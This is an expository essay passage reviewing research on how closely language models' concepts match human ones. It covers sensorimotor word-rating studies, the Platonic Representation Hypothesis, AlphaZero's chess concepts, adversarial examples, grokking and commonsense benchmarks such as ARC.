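If the arguments from embodiment are right, models should do worst where a concept depends on the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, had no direct link to sensing or moving. Six concerned the senses, including the sense of the body's inner state, and five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the same words under the same instructions.

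Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people, and those people with one another, which avoids the problem with panel averages. They counted the cases in which they found no evidence that a model was less similar to people than people were to one another.

| Kind of scale | Cases in which a model was about as close to a person as people are to each other |
|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor | 16 of 28 |
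| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

Only GPT-4 reached the human level on any of the sensory or motor scales. It also reached that level on all seven remaining scales, including pleasantness and excitement. The distances between words showed a similar pattern. Both GPT models matched people best on the scales that were not directly sensory or motor, and worst on the motor ones. The two Google models matched people about equally poorly on the sensory and motor scales.

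Some of these results differ for more recent models. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models an older rating test with 751 nouns and 14 scales. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings. The paper puts the human ceiling at 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best models are either somewhat below the ceiling or almost at it. On the five sensory scales, the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with the human ratings.

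Movement remained a weak point. On the one scale about movement, Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated with people at only 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.39. Some smaller models did better, and Gemma 3 12B reached 0.69. A single scale is weak evidence, but the result agrees with what Xu and colleagues found on five scales.

### Describing abstract ideas freely

A question about how strongly "justice" relates to emotion already names the property to consider, so the model only has to supply a number. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore also asked the 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier experiment. They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensing and moving, inner states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations. For "art", someone might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or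 a favourite concert.

The models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and mentioned inner states and emotions much less often. They mentioned sensory and social matters about as often as people did, but not for the same words. The correlation between how often people and models used each kind of property for each word was only 0.37 for the best model, against a ceiling of 0.97. In a second experiment, with different people and 236 different abstract words, the best model reached 0.36, against a ceiling of 0.91. For concrete words the correlations were somewhat higher, between 0.29 and 0.53.

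These ceilings make the gap look larger than it is. They compare one panel's average with another's, and in the second experiment each word had answers from about 30 people. By the formula above, a ceiling of 0.91 implies a correlation of only about 0.25 between two individuals, and of about 0.48 between one individual and the panel's average. So the best model, at 0.36, falls about 0.12 short of a typical person, compared with 0.55 short of the ceiling. This comparison favors the model, though, because its score is the average of ten runs, which removes most of its random variation, whereas a person answers only once. The shortage of inner states is also too consistent across models to be noise.

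The sorting could have introduced errors, because another language model did most of it. In the first experiment, this model agreed with an expert's labels 67 per cent of the time, while two human coders in the original study agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time. But when people sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the correlations hardly changed.

The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, although they came from different companies. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) also found similarities among the internal representations of 23 models that had received only pretraining. They recorded how a word's internal vector changed when the surrounding phrase drew attention to its category, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. Each word's vector moved in its own direction,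 but the pattern of movements in one model predicted the pattern in another better than chance. If models share similarities like these, their agreement is poor evidence that they represent a human concept correctly.

Chlapanis and colleagues searched inside two models for the missing information. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features that researchers can often interpret. For most kinds of sensory, emotional and social content, they found features whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even just before the model listed properties. Strengthening one of these features made the model give more answers of the matching kind. The models thus hold much of the relevant information about abstract words but use it less than people do when describing those words. Similarly, a person who describes a party as an "event" and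 a "gathering" also knows that parties can be fun or awkward.

### Ratings and shared brain activity

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared human and model concepts by relating both to brain activity. A Mandarin speaker retold eight stories while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of the speaker's brain. Another 22 people listened to the recordings in the same kind of scanner. Twenty other people and five models rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions: perception, movement, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive.

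The analysis had two stages. Hong and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how the speaker's brain responded to the meaning of each word, then used this estimate to predict the listeners' brain activity. They counted only what the ratings added to the sounds of the words:

added value = R²(sounds and ratings) − R²(sounds alone).

The models' ratings predicted the listeners' activity about as well as the human ratings did, and both did much better than random numbers. Predictions from either source also helped explain which listeners understood the stories best.

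Although the totals were similar, the ten dimensions were organised differently in models and people. This similarity analysis compared dimensions rather than words, for example by testing whether emotion relates to socialness in the same way for models and people. Animacy stood apart from the other dimensions in the models' ratings, while space stood out most in people's. In the links with brain activity, Hong and colleagues found the largest differences between models and people in animacy, emotion and socialness.

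Hong and colleagues counted a model's dimension as diverging from people if it helped to predict the listeners' brain activity even after they had used all the human ratings. By this measure, emotion diverged in all five models. But a rating that helps to predict human brain activity reflects something about people, even if twenty raters missed it. The emotion result also seems to conflict with the near-human ratings of pleasantness that Xu and colleagues found, but the conflict may not be real, since a model's ratings can correlate well with people's and still have a different relationship to brain activity. The study also used only one speaker, so we can't tell how much of the pattern is particular to that person.

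### Are larger models more human-like?

The studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are more like people. Hong and colleagues found that they were, while Chlapanis and colleagues found no such trend when models listed properties. Studdiford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between a model's number of parameters and how well it matched people, but size made no difference once they accounted for other features.

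For example, children with bigger feet read better, but only because they are older. Among children of the same age, foot size doesn't predict reading ability. Larger models likewise tend to differ from smaller ones in ways other than size. When Studdiford and colleagues estimated the effects of all the features together, instruction training mattered most. The width of a model's layers and the length of text it can handle also helped, but the number of parameters had no measurable additional effect.

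Hong and colleagues could not separate size from these other features. They tested only five models, four of them from OpenAI, and ranked them by outside estimates of their size because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. They say the ranking stands for general capability. Anything that improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 could have caused the trend. Hu and colleagues also found that a model's similarity to the most capable model they studied was more closely related to its score on a general knowledge test than to its size.

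The effect of model size also depends on the type of test. *The Grounding Gap* found that larger models did much better on sensory ratings, where the correlation rose from −0.09 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.70 in the 27-billion-parameter version. Ratings of inner states and social matters were already fairly good in small models and improved much less. But when models chose which properties to mention, Qwen3 8B, a small model, scored 0.37, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Larger models were better at judging how a thing looks or tastes when asked, but no more likely to describe a concept such as "justice" as a person would.

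The effect of instruction training has at least two possible explanations. It may bring a model's concepts closer to ours, as Studdiford and colleagues believe, because objects of the same kind moved closer together on the map. It may also just make models better at answering the question. A model that has only been pretrained might continue the question with another question, which would add noise to its map even if its concepts were close to ours. In the few model families where researchers could compare successive stages, training on good examples and on preferences between answers improved the match, while rewards for verifiably correct results had less effect. If developers rely more on such rewards, models may become more capable without becoming more human-like in this respect.

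### Do the gaps fall where embodiment predicts?

Movement fits the prediction best, since several strong models still rate it inaccurately and larger models aren't reliably better. But Xu and colleagues suggest that either models lack the experience of moving, or people write less about their movements than about what they see. Most people have never described which muscles they use to stand up, for example. If the second explanation is right, more text about movement would help. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes research in which extra training on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. This suggests a model can learn to make these judgements without a body, although it still needs people to report their bodily experience.

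The prediction about the senses held for the older models but fits recent ratings much less well. Training on images may have helped. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had trained on images, improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 mostly on scales related to vision, but the two models differ in many other ways. But in *The Grounding Gap*, the text-only Qwen3 8B correlated with people at 0.81 on the sensory scales, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which also handles images, reached only 0.30. Studdiford and colleagues also found no benefit from images, though they had few such models to test. People can also learn about sensory qualities through language. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that people acquire new concepts both by sensing and acting and from language alone. Xu and colleagues cite research on people born with little or no sight who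 respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do.

Models can judge how pleasant or emotional a word is, but they mention inner states less often than people do. This may be because they have read about feelings such as grief but never felt them, or because post-training has taught them to explain words as a dictionary would. Comparing the properties that models list before and after post-training would help to decide between these explanations.

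The gaps in animacy and socialness fit Collins's argument about living in society better than Dreyfus's argument about the body. Some gaps, such as the poorer results for words with several meanings, fit neither argument. Overall, the results count against the strong claim that a system without a body cannot acquire our concepts of bodily things. They are compatible with the weaker claim that bodily and social experience affects which features of a concept come to mind first.

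### What similarity scores cannot show

Two sets of ratings can correlate highly and still differ. If people rate three remarks 1, 2 and 3 for rudeness and a model rates them 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, though the model's ratings are all four points higher. Comparing distances between concepts can hide even more. Suppose a model reverses a 1-to-7 scale of pleasantness, giving pleasant words the scores people give to unpleasant ones. The distance between any two words stays the same, because scores of 7 and 2 become 1 and 6, which are also five points apart. Representational similarity analysis, which compares these distances, would therefore show perfect agreement between the model and people. Researchers can catch this by checking each scale separately, as Xu and colleagues did.

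Averages also hide differences between people. A model that closely matches the average answers of 12,000 people may not match any group of them well. Most of these studies collected their human answers in one language or a few countries.

It is also unclear how the scores bear on the philosophical arguments. Grounding is the link between concepts and experience or things in the world. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if models with and without grounding show no measurable differences, there is little basis for saying that it matters to the questions at hand. This is a sensible rule for psychologists who want to predict what people will do, but applying it doesn't test theories in which meaning depends on history or a shared life.

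Finally, the tests cover a limited set of words and situations, most of them ordinary, so a model could do well on all of them and still have a few concepts like Ben's version of "green".

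## Is the overlap copied from human text or forced by the world?

Language models group everyday objects much as people do, but we cannot tell why from a similarity score. The models may have copied our concepts from our writing, or those concepts may fit the world so well that any capable learner would arrive at them, as Minsky argued for objects, causes and numbers.

The cause of the overlap matters most for systems that learn mainly by trial and error. If a household robot got its concept of a plate only from human writing, it could lose that concept once it starts learning from rewards. But if the concept helps the robot predict what happens in a kitchen, practice should strengthen it. A learner with no human data should share few of our concepts if the overlap is only copied from human text, but many if the world forces it. Such learners are rare, so most researchers have compared networks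 trained on different kinds of data.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a cake and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same cake. If the hypothesis is right, a network that learns from enough pictures and another that learns from enough sentences should come to represent the cake in similar ways.

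To test this, they used photographs with captions. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and two inputs are neighbours if their lists are similar. For each photograph i, let Aᵢ be the k photographs that a vision model places closest to it. Let Bᵢ be the k captions that a language model places closest to the caption of i. The alignment score is the average, over all the photographs, of

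(number of items in both Aᵢ and Bᵢ) ÷ k.

Suppose k is 3, and the vision model puts a photograph of a birthday cake next to those of a pie, a candle and a paper hat. The language model puts the cake's caption next to those of the pie, the candle and a speech. The models agree on two of the three neighbours, so the cake scores ⅔. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about k ÷ (n − 1) for n photographs.

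Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models that had learned only from text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. But the score for this match reached only 0.16, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

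"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions when several fit the data.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, x and y, happened close together. Under mild conditions, the best representation makes their similarity equal, up to a constant, to

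log [P(x and y together) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))].

If cakes appear in 1 per cent of scenes, candles in 2 per cent and both in 0.5 per cent, they occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 25 is about 3.2. This number is the same whether the observations are pictures or words, so networks trained on either end up with the same similarities. In a real example, models that learned which colours occur together in images and models that learned from text alone both arranged colours roughly as human perception does.

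Real pictures and sentences do not correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues concede that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total eclipse. A model trained on pictures and a model trained on text can match only in what both kinds of data contain. This seriously limits the common sense they can share. For example, a photograph of a cake doesn't show who is supposed to get the last slice.

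### How the hypothesis fared in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can make two networks look more alike. Networks that use longer lists of numbers to represent each input get higher scores by chance on measures that compare the whole arrangement at once. Deeper networks also get higher scores by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers mean more comparisons to choose from.

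To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs, and repeated the entire comparison many times. They took as a threshold the score that shuffled data would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, one common measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the ability of the language model. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which things were close together, but not about how close they were.

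*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found agreement beyond immediate neighbours too. The researchers linked all the items in each model using the set of connections with the smallest total length, then counted the connections that two models shared. This agreement generally rose with the models' capacity, but was weaker when the lengths of the connections also had to match.

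*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes the most consequential critique, which is that the original comparison used only 1,024 photographs. In a collection that small, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. With millions of photographs, the models can make different but reasonable matches, because the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

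Koepke and colleagues found that, for one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the measure had not failed. Overlap between vision and language stayed steady when the neighbourhood always contained 1 per cent of the collection. Both kinds of model form similar broad categories, such as cars and cakes, but organise the cars differently. More detailed captions increased agreement, but it levelled off at captions of 100 to 250 words, well below the level for two models of the same kind.

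Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models still matched vision models more closely. Among recent models, this trend no longer held when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, but it partly held for tests closer to plain text prediction.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that all capable networks approach one representation, therefore has little support as of October 2026. The evidence that networks agree on coarse categories and on which things are related has held up much better. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks the competing claims by strength and defines the probability that two independently trained models satisfy each one. This is more useful than asking whether models "converge", because two models can agree on which items are neighbours but disagree on the distances between them.

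Researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for alignment overwhelming but finds no consensus about its endpoint. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures like those used to support the hypothesis cannot determine what a representation is about. For example, if flies and small dark specks usually appear together, we can't tell from similar patterns in two networks whether either network represents flies, specks or both.

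Another limitation of these tests matters more for deciding whether the overlap is copied from people or forced by the world. The vision models may have been trained without text, but people took the photographs. People photograph birthday cakes far more often than the backs of fridges, and they usually put the cake in the middle. Categories common to pictures and text could therefore reflect what people find worth recording. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could also push designs towards human-like representations.

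### Natural abstractions

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, offers a different reason to expect common concepts. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out detail. Wentworth thinks the physical world allows very short summaries, because most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. Let X be the complete state of a thing, Y something distant, and f(X) a summary. The summary is good if

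P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)),

which means that someone who knows the summary can predict Y about as well as someone who knows every detail. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. For a gas in a closed box, chaotic collisions soon wipe out information about where each particle began, while the total energy, the volume and the number of particles stay the same.

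The hypothesis is that most systems have such short summaries, that people's everyday concepts are among them, and that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. If all three claims are true, an AI that had never met us might still have concepts of trees, rocks and people.

Supporters add that natural concepts have gaps between them, so no equally natural concept is almost but not quite "tree". This would count against Ben's version of "green", with its cut-off in 2030. Nothing happens to emeralds in 2030, so the date adds nothing to a useful summary of them. A learner could still form his concept, but it would have little reason to.

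Human cultures make the strong version doubtful. Some traditional navigators in the Pacific keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists found this so unfamiliar that some mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. These navigators sail the same sea under the same stars, with the same kind of brain, as sailors who use charts. A defender can plausibly reply that both groups chose from the same limited stock of good concepts, but then the world only narrows the options, and a learner's tools and purposes determine which it takes.

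Wentworth wanted to build an algorithm that would find the natural concepts in any environment and show them in a standard form. In 2023, *Natural Abstractions* supplied formal proofs for several of his theoretical results but criticised his research agenda's progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the agenda. The theory explains why minds might converge, but researchers have tested it far less than the Platonic hypothesis.

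### A chess player that never saw a human game

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, comes close to the learner we need. It began with the rules of chess and a network with random parameters, then played against itself. The network estimated who would win and which moves looked promising, and a search used these estimates to look ahead. Training adjusted the network's estimates to match the search results and the outcomes of the games. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player without seeing a human game.

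McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside the network. Many came from Stockfish, a chess program whose human authors had written formulas for such things as the value of the pieces, their freedom to move and the safety of the king. For each concept, McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple weighted sum,

predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

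where the z's are activity levels in one layer of the network. They then tried the formula on new positions. If such a simple formula predicts king safety well, the network holds that information in an accessible form. They repeated this for different layers and at different points in training.

Researchers could read many of the concepts from AlphaZero's network, and a large share of them emerged in the first tens of thousands of its million training steps. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared versions from successive stages of training. He attributed much of the early improvement, up to about 32,000 steps, to learning the value of the pieces. AlphaZero then got better at judging king safety, and later at judging which attacks would succeed. Human beginners also usually learn early that a queen is worth more than a bishop.

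AlphaZero reached much of the same chess knowledge as humans, though its openings developed differently. In the earliest recorded human games, most players began by advancing the king's pawn, and first moves became more varied later. AlphaZero began by trying many first moves and gradually settled on a few.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn a concept without people supplying it. But a formula can extract information that the network never uses in choosing a move. It also finds only the concepts researchers think to look for, so finding human concepts doesn't show how much else the network has learned.

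Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players may not. They looked for patterns of activity in the network that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games and if positions that illustrated it helped a weaker version of the network choose better moves.

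Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players and no comparison group, we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. But the result suggests that people can learn a concept that is missing from human play. Many of the solutions combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, for instance by giving up material for a lasting advantage that most players would not have thought worth the sacrifice. They were therefore much less foreign than the untranslatable maps that Cappelen and Dever imagine.

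Chess makes a good control because its rules alone determine what works. A player who ignores the king's safety loses, whatever anyone has written about it. But this also limits what we can conclude from chess. A host playing a guest's six-year-old may decide to lose, and AlphaZero could never have discovered why, because nothing in its games rewarded kindness to an opponent.

Chess is also a single task, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that perform well on many. A robot that learned by acting in the world would be a better test. But *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have largely left open whether the hypothesis extends to models that predict the effects of actions.

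### Useful patterns that people overlook

A network can also learn things from the world that people do not notice. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network make a mistake. For example, an altered photograph may still look like a dog to us while the network confidently classifies it as a cat. Researchers at first tended to regard such errors as simple defects.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggested that the network was responding to real information. Take a network that has to decide between cats (y = +1) and other things (y = −1), and let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in image x. The pattern is useful if, on average,

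y × f(x) > 0,

so that it tends to be positive for cats and negative for everything else. It is robustly useful if this remains true after someone makes the most damaging small change to each image. Pointed ears are probably robust in this sense, but a faint texture could be useful and still easy to reverse.

Their main experiment used images from ten categories. They altered each photograph slightly until a trained network put it in a different category, then relabelled it as that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these images, nearly all of which a person would call mislabelled, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

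The network was right 63 per cent of the time when the false categories were picked at random, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, each category was given the label of the next one on the list, so a network that relied on visible features would give consistently wrong answers. Accuracy was still 44 per cent. The faint patterns must therefore have carried real information about cats in ordinary photographs.

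Later research weakened the contrast between networks and people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these patterns lost most of their value for networks that had learned from images without labels. Some of these patterns may therefore be shortcuts specific to one kind of training, which fits the view that more general learners have fewer options. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered to push a network towards "cat" more often than chance, so human vision apparently picks up a little of what the networks use.

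Even so, the experiment with false labels shows that a concept can come from the world without being a human one, because the world contains more regularities than people use. A system that learned only from cameras might track real features of cats and still make mistakes that no child would make.

### Adding numbers by turning angles

Two learners can also agree on every answer but reach it by different methods. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The training data contained only some of the possible sums and their answers. The network first memorised these and, much later in training, learned to solve the sums it had not seen.

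Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did so. On a 12-hour clock, the method would run as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle. An hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Record the cosine and sine of each, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and about −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°.
2. Combine them with the formulas from school trigonometry for the sum of two angles:
 cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
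 sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87
 These belong to an angle of 60°, or 2 o'clock.
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c). The answer 2 gets the highest possible score, 1, while 1 and 3 get about 0.87 and 8 gets −1.

With 113 numbers on the dial, the closest wrong answers would score more than 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score. The network therefore did the calculation at several speeds, turning the angle by a different amount for each step along the dial. Different wrong answers come close at different speeds. Only the right answer scores high at every speed, so its total is clearly the highest when the network adds up the scores.

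No one had programmed the network to use cosines. Mathematicians would recognise the method, but few people would use it to work out when a five-hour journey will end. The task doesn't force every network to use it, either. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes in a network's design could lead it to a different procedure for the same sums.

Human text doesn't guarantee human methods either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a related use of angles in three language models, though the models had presumably read many explanations of how to carry the one. For numbers, the world seems to fix the right answers much more firmly than the way to compute them. An unfamiliar method is harmless if we only need a model to count the guests correctly, but it makes the model's errors harder to predict.

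### Concepts of things and concepts of people

These cases suggest that the world shapes concepts of objects more than it shapes social concepts. A robot that treats a plate and the table under it as one object will soon break something, whether or not it has learned from human text. But even the concept of a plate depends partly on us. A creature the size of an ant, with no interest in meals, could know the shape and weight of every plate in the house and have no reason to group them together.

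Social concepts depend much more on people, but they aren't arbitrary, because once people exist, they are part of the world a learner has to predict. A guest who has taken offence will talk less, leave early and perhaps decline the next invitation. "Offended" is a short summary that predicts all of this, so a machine that dealt with many guests might discover the concept without learning it from human text. In Wentworth's terms, it could be a natural abstraction for any system that lives among people, though it could be useless to other systems.

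The boundaries of social concepts also change with what people want from them. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, the law changed so that owners could not forbid flights overhead. The land and the air had not changed, so physical observation of them would not have revealed the new limit.

Language models also seem to treat abstract words as less fixed than concrete ones. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, changes of context moved abstract words in more varied directions, though the correlations were modest (0.21 to 0.41 in size). Abstract words also depend heavily on context for people, so this result does not show that models misunderstand them. But it is another reason not to assume that what holds for concrete words like "plate" will hold for abstract words like "fair".

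Moral concepts are the hardest case. Any group of agents that share food or divide work might need some notion of a fair share, just as they might need arithmetic. But people disagree about whether a cake should be split equally or whether the hungriest guest or the baker should get more. Our answers draw on feelings such as sympathy and resentment, which have a long evolutionary history. A learner without those feelings could find cooperation useful and still have a different idea of what is fair. None of the networks that learned without human text faced such a question, so their success with chess and addition gives us little reason to expect that they would answer it as we do.

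Further training by trial and error is therefore likely to affect some concepts more than others. If a robot's idea of a plate goes slightly wrong, it will break a plate and learn from the mistake. Its idea of rudeness gets corrected only if someone's reaction counts towards the reward, and people who are offended don't always show it.

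## Do language models make the same everyday and moral judgements as people?

A model can have the concept of rudeness and still call the wrong things rude. To test for this, researchers need to know the right answers, but people often disagree about them. Test designers have usually written the answers themselves. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of such tests in which new raters disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers. A model that scores well may therefore share only the common sense of the test's designer.

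### Scoring common sense when people disagree

Nguyen and colleagues score people and models against the answers of a large group of people. Suppose five people and a model consider three statements. For each statement, they answer the study's two questions, one about their own view and one about most people's. We record the model's probability of answering "yes".

| Statement | People who agree | People who think most would agree | Model: "I agree" | Model: "most would agree" |
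|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake goes stale if you leave it out | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A guest should offer to wash up | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| It is rude to refuse a second slice | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first measure treats the model as one more respondent and counts a probability of at least 0.5 as a "yes". Most of the five people accept the first two statements and reject the third. The model agrees with the majority on two of the three, so its consensus score is ⅔. It correctly predicts the majority's answer on all three, so its awareness score is 1. Its commonsensicality is √(⅔ × 1), or about 0.82.

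The second measure scores the statements. If a share d of a population agrees with a statement, then

consensus = 2 × |d − 0.5|,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. Awareness is the share of the population that correctly predicts its own majority. The statement's score is √(consensus × awareness). To apply this to a model, Nguyen and colleagues treat its probabilities as shares of an imaginary population, so that 0.05 means 5 per cent agree.

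| Statement | Score among people | Score in the model's population |
|---|---|---|
| Cake goes stale | √(1 × 1) = 1 | √(1 × 1) = 1 |
| Offer to wash up | √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 | √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 |
| Refuse a second slice | √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6 | √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8 |

The two columns correlate at 0.91, although the people and the model take opposite sides on washing up. The second measure shows only whether two populations are united or divided over the same statements, not which side they take, so it needs to be read alongside the first.

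Nguyen and colleagues used the statements and American raters from Whiting and Watts's survey, which had about 23 ratings per statement. They asked the models to rate every statement. The statements came from news stories, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, databases built for AI research and suggestions from online participants.

The median person had a commonsensicality of 79.4 per cent. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, had the highest score of the models, 82.3 per cent, which was higher than that of 64.5 per cent of people. GPT-5 scored 75.7 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 75.4 per cent, both below Mistral's much smaller 7-billion-parameter model at 80.4 per cent. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 8.6 points. But the models that users liked best in side-by-side comparisons did not score significantly higher.

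On the second measure, the best models correlated with people at 0.41 to 0.43, and GPT-4o at only 0.13. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The real gap is larger than the difference between these figures, because each half has only about a dozen ratings per statement, while the models are compared with the average of all 23. The formula for panels in the section on concepts gives a correlation of about 0.75 between two full samples of this size. A model that matched the underlying population exactly would correlate with the sample average at about √0.75, or 0.87.

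A model could score lower for reasons other than a lack of common sense. If 55 per cent of Americans agree with a saying, most people in a random group of 23 will still disagree with it about three times in ten, so even a perfect judge of public opinion would lose points. Some statements are political, such as one that praises a candidate for Congress, and developers often train models to stay out of politics. GPT-5 sided with the majority on 71.9 per cent of statements but correctly predicted the majority view on 79.6 per cent, so it often predicted what people think without endorsing it. GPT-5 also had instructions to leave out any reasoning. It was the newest model in the study, and later models may do better.

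Language models do very well on questions that have a right answer. One multiple-choice test of everyday science includes a question about whether a magnet would attract a wooden hairbrush, oranges, glassware or zippers. GPT-4o got 96.6 per cent of the test right, compared with 91.7 per cent for people. Yet its commonsensicality was 75.2 per cent, below that of the median person. Knowing that zippers are metal is evidently a different ability from knowing what other people take for granted, and older tests of common sense mostly measured the first.

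### Puzzles that need no culture

Researchers can also get around human disagreement by testing only what everyone shares. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of visual puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the test taker sees a few pairs of pictures, usually three or so, in which some rule turns the first picture into the second. They then have two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new picture. For example, the rule might be that every coloured shape slides down until it hits something.

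The puzzles require no language and no facts about history or geography. They assume only core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, which Chollet took from Spelke's research on infants. *ARC Prize 2025* says that children typically acquire these ideas before the age of four and that all humans share them. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), this restriction is meant to compare people and machines fairly by making the result depend less on what each has already learned. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, and having memorised the internet should help a system little with these puzzles.

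Frontier models eventually learned to solve such puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, at $13.62 per task. In a competition that strictly limited computing power, the best system scored 24 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder kind in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a sequence of moves. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Human testers could solve every game, while the best frontier system scored 0.50 per cent.

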